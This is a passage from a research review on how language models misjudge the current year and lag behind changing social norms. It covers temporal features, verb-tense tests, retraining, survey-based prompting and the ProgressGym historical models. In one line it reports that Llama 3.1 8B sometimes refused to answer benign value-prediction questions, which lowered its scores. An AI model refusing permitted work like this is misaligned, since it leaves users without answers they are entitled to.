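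Steering models towards a single year has been less successful. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) describes, for each year from 2020 to 2024, about 40 internal features that become active when that year is relevant. Amplifying them did not reliably change which year the model treated as the present.

### Two senses of the current year

The skew may be hard to correct partly because a model has no single estimate of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of measuring that estimate. The first is to ask the model what year it is, and the second is to have it continue phrases like "In 1960 there", varying the year, to find when it switches from "was" to "is" or "will be".

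In 13 base models, the year implied by verb tense was on average within 10 months of the end of the training text. Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia test was off by 2.7 years for the same models. A model's use of tense can thus be more up to date than its factual knowledge, which is another reason to doubt that its norms have one effective date.

The year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply also respond differently to correction. van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small version of the open model OLMo 2 to use a date in its instructions, then gave it 351 different years. When asked directly, it named the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Shifting every year in the fine-tuning text easily moved the stated year, but moved the tenses exactly to the target in only one of eight attempts. Direct edits to the weights could change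 either the stated year or the tenses without changing the other. Bigger models did not reliably do better, although Qwen3.5-27B adjusted its tenses to the year it was given about half the time.

Nobody has tried this with norms. Models presumably learn most norms the way they learn tense, from countless sentences that take them for granted. If so, a chatbot told that it is 2026 could repeat the date correctly and still assume what people assumed in 2015. Daryani and colleagues found that naming a recent survey year hardly changed models' answers, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

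### Renewing post-training

Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, so developers can repeat it more often. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, provide some evidence that recent labeled examples help more than recent raw text. They fine-tuned ten models on older labeled tweets and tested them on newer ones. On some tasks, the models did worse than when the labeled examples included tweets from the test period. On the three tasks where a comparison was possible, performance dropped about as much for models already trained on raw tweets from the test period.

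The largest drop, 4.5 points, was in recognizing hate speech, the task most closely tied to social norms. But the test tweets all came from ten days in March 2015, immediately after the training tweets. People's ideas of what is hateful cannot have changed much in that time, so new events and unfamiliar names are a likelier explanation for the drop.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating models, points out that preference training normally makes one pass over a fixed set of ratings, so developers have to rerun the whole process when norms change. A continual version would train on new ratings while penalizing the model for departing from behavior that passed earlier tests. Because the penalty protects outdated manners as well as useful safeguards, weakening it to change the manners also puts the safeguards at risk. Someone still has to decide which old behavior is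 worth keeping. Frequent updates to the same model also risk strengthening its traits, as Roe and colleagues found when each round of preference training built on the last.

Stańczak and colleagues suggest editing a model directly as another way to keep up with changing norms. But in the experiments with verb tense, an edit that corrected one expression of the year did not change the other. An edit that changed a model's answer about remote work might likewise not change its judgments of remote workers.

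### Supplying recent surveys

A cheaper remedy is to put current evidence in the prompt. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) report one of the few tests that concern values rather than facts. They used World Values Survey results from three waves in China and the United States, and divided the respondents into 51 groups by sex, age, education and income. Models had to predict each group's most common answer in the latest wave, from 2017 or 2018, given the group's answer in the previous wave and an analysis of how major events in between might have affected it.

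The table gives scores out of 100 for two models without any fine-tuning, on questions that appeared in all three waves.

| Information in the prompt | Qwen3-14B, China | Qwen3-14B, US | Llama 3.1 8B, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group and year | 59.8 | 52.3 | 52.8 |
| Group, year and previous answer | 67.3 | 64.1 | 44.5 |
| Group, year, previous answer and events | 72.2 | 66.6 | 63.1 |

Earlier survey answers helped Qwen considerably. Llama did worse with them unless it was also given the events, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. After fine-tuning on the change between the two earlier waves, the best model for American groups reached about 80.

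The choice of events mattered a lot. In one comparison for the American groups, the model scored 60.9 with three events that matched the values in question, 58.0 with no events, and 43.9 with three random events, so adding irrelevant news lowered its score. A chatbot that looks up a norm and finds unrelated headlines could end up less accurate than if it had not searched.

The models came out years after the surveys they had to predict, so their training text may include the results, although Pi and colleagues describe this as forecasting. The comparison also leaves out the simplest forecast, which is that each group will give the same answer as last time. Since many values change slowly, that forecast might do well. Scoring only the most common answer hides gradual change, because a group whose approval fell from 80% to 55% would count as unchanged.

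*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) notes that language models are weak at following developments over time, which forecasting values requires. For most practical purposes, a recent survey is safer than a prediction from an old one. But surveys cost money and cover only a few hundred questions, while people ask chatbots about thousands of small matters that no pollster has raised.

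### Testing on recent data

Old test questions can give a false impression of how well any remedy works. Thomas and colleagues evaluated 19 open models on 12 dated collections of tasks, mostly scientific and professional. Results on the latest year's data best predicted the following year's performance, with about a third less error than an average over all earlier years.

None of the tasks measured norms, but the lesson probably applies to them too. A high average score on surveys from 2006, 2012 and 2018 is weak evidence that a model knows the norms of 2026. A short annual poll on norms that are changing quickly would be more informative than another large set of old questions. Developers would also have to keep the newest results out of the training text.

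### Should a model follow current norms at all?

All of these corrections assume that a model ought to have today's norms. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes this. Societies have held moral views that nearly everyone now rejects, such as the acceptance of slavery, and a model that followed such a society's norms would have helped keep those views in place. People in 2026 may be making similar mistakes without noticing.

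To study how values change, researchers built 18 historical models, a smaller and a larger one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each was a copy of Llama 3 trained further on text from its century. The researchers then taught all the models to converse using the same examples, chosen to avoid moral opinions and signs of any particular period. To measure how similar two models' values were, they asked each model 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews and condensed its answers into 19 numbers.

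In the framework's three tasks, the historical models play the people of each century and an AI system learns from them.

- **Following:** the system sees each century's preferences in turn and has to stay close to them.
- **Predicting:** it sees the same preferences but scores more for resembling the centuries still to come.
- **Jointly shaping change:** the historical model also learns from the system, and the score depends on how far this moves it towards later values.

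Qiu and colleagues tried retraining the system on the latest preferences at each step, and they also tried extending the trend. If approval had gone from 50% to 60%, for example, the second strategy would train the system on a guess of 70%. Neither strategy did consistently better. On the prediction task, the better version of trend-following scored 29.5 and retraining scored 23.3 with one method of preference training, but with another method trend-following scored 30.1 and retraining scored 31.7.

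The researchers call these results exploratory. Nine centuries give at most eight changes to learn from, almost all the text is in English, and every model started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on text from the modern web. The researchers also say the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited degree.

The researchers say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress, but the predicting task rewards a system for resembling whatever came later. If a society had turned from tolerance to persecution, a system that predicted this change would have scored well. Trends in values can also reverse, as they did in six of the countries Daryani and colleagues studied, so extending a trend is risky even as a forecast.

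### The case for keeping up

The objections to following current norms are strong, but an uncorrected model also follows majority opinion, either that of an older majority or a blend of several. A few decades ago, most Americans opposed same-sex marriage. A model that lags behind opinion is more likely to repeat views like that than one that keeps up, even though nobody decided that the older view was better. If developers choose the norms themselves instead, a few companies decide for everyone else.

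*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses mathematical models and simulations to support keeping AI values up to date with changing norms. The models and simulations pair people with AI assistants in a world where conditions keep shifting, and vary how firmly the assistants hold to fixed values. Strong, fixed alignment kept people from adapting in time, and more adaptive alignment did better. This result is partly built into the design, because the simulated world changes in ways that make old values a handicap. If people were drifting towards something harmful, an assistant that held them back might help them.

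Even a fully up-to-date model would be wrong for legal cases that depend on the norms of an earlier date, such as a dispute over a 2016 accident. To judge such a case, a model has to disregard what came later. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a way to train models to stay within a cutoff date, rather than just instructing them to. Its tests count claims that draw on later information. Hindsight about norms would be harder to detect, because a modern opinion about what was careless in 2016 may not mention any later event.

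Much of the disagreement eases if a model keeps its report of a norm separate from its advice. If a user asks whether working from home is unprofessional, the model could give the share of office workers in a given country who thought so in a given survey, and then make a recommendation on other grounds. The report can accurately describe a norm that the model does not recommend following. It can also describe the norms of 2016 when a court needs to know them. Researchers can check the report against surveys, but they have no comparable way to check the recommendation.

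The separation has limits. People often treat what most others do as a reason to do it themselves, so even a neutral report can strengthen a norm, and an outdated one can hold back a change. A chatbot that drafts a wedding invitation or a reference letter also has to adopt some norm without comment, because the user asked only for the draft. And many of a model's norms never appear in its reports. For example, a model could describe current opinion about race correctly and still rate a job applicant lower for writing in African American English.
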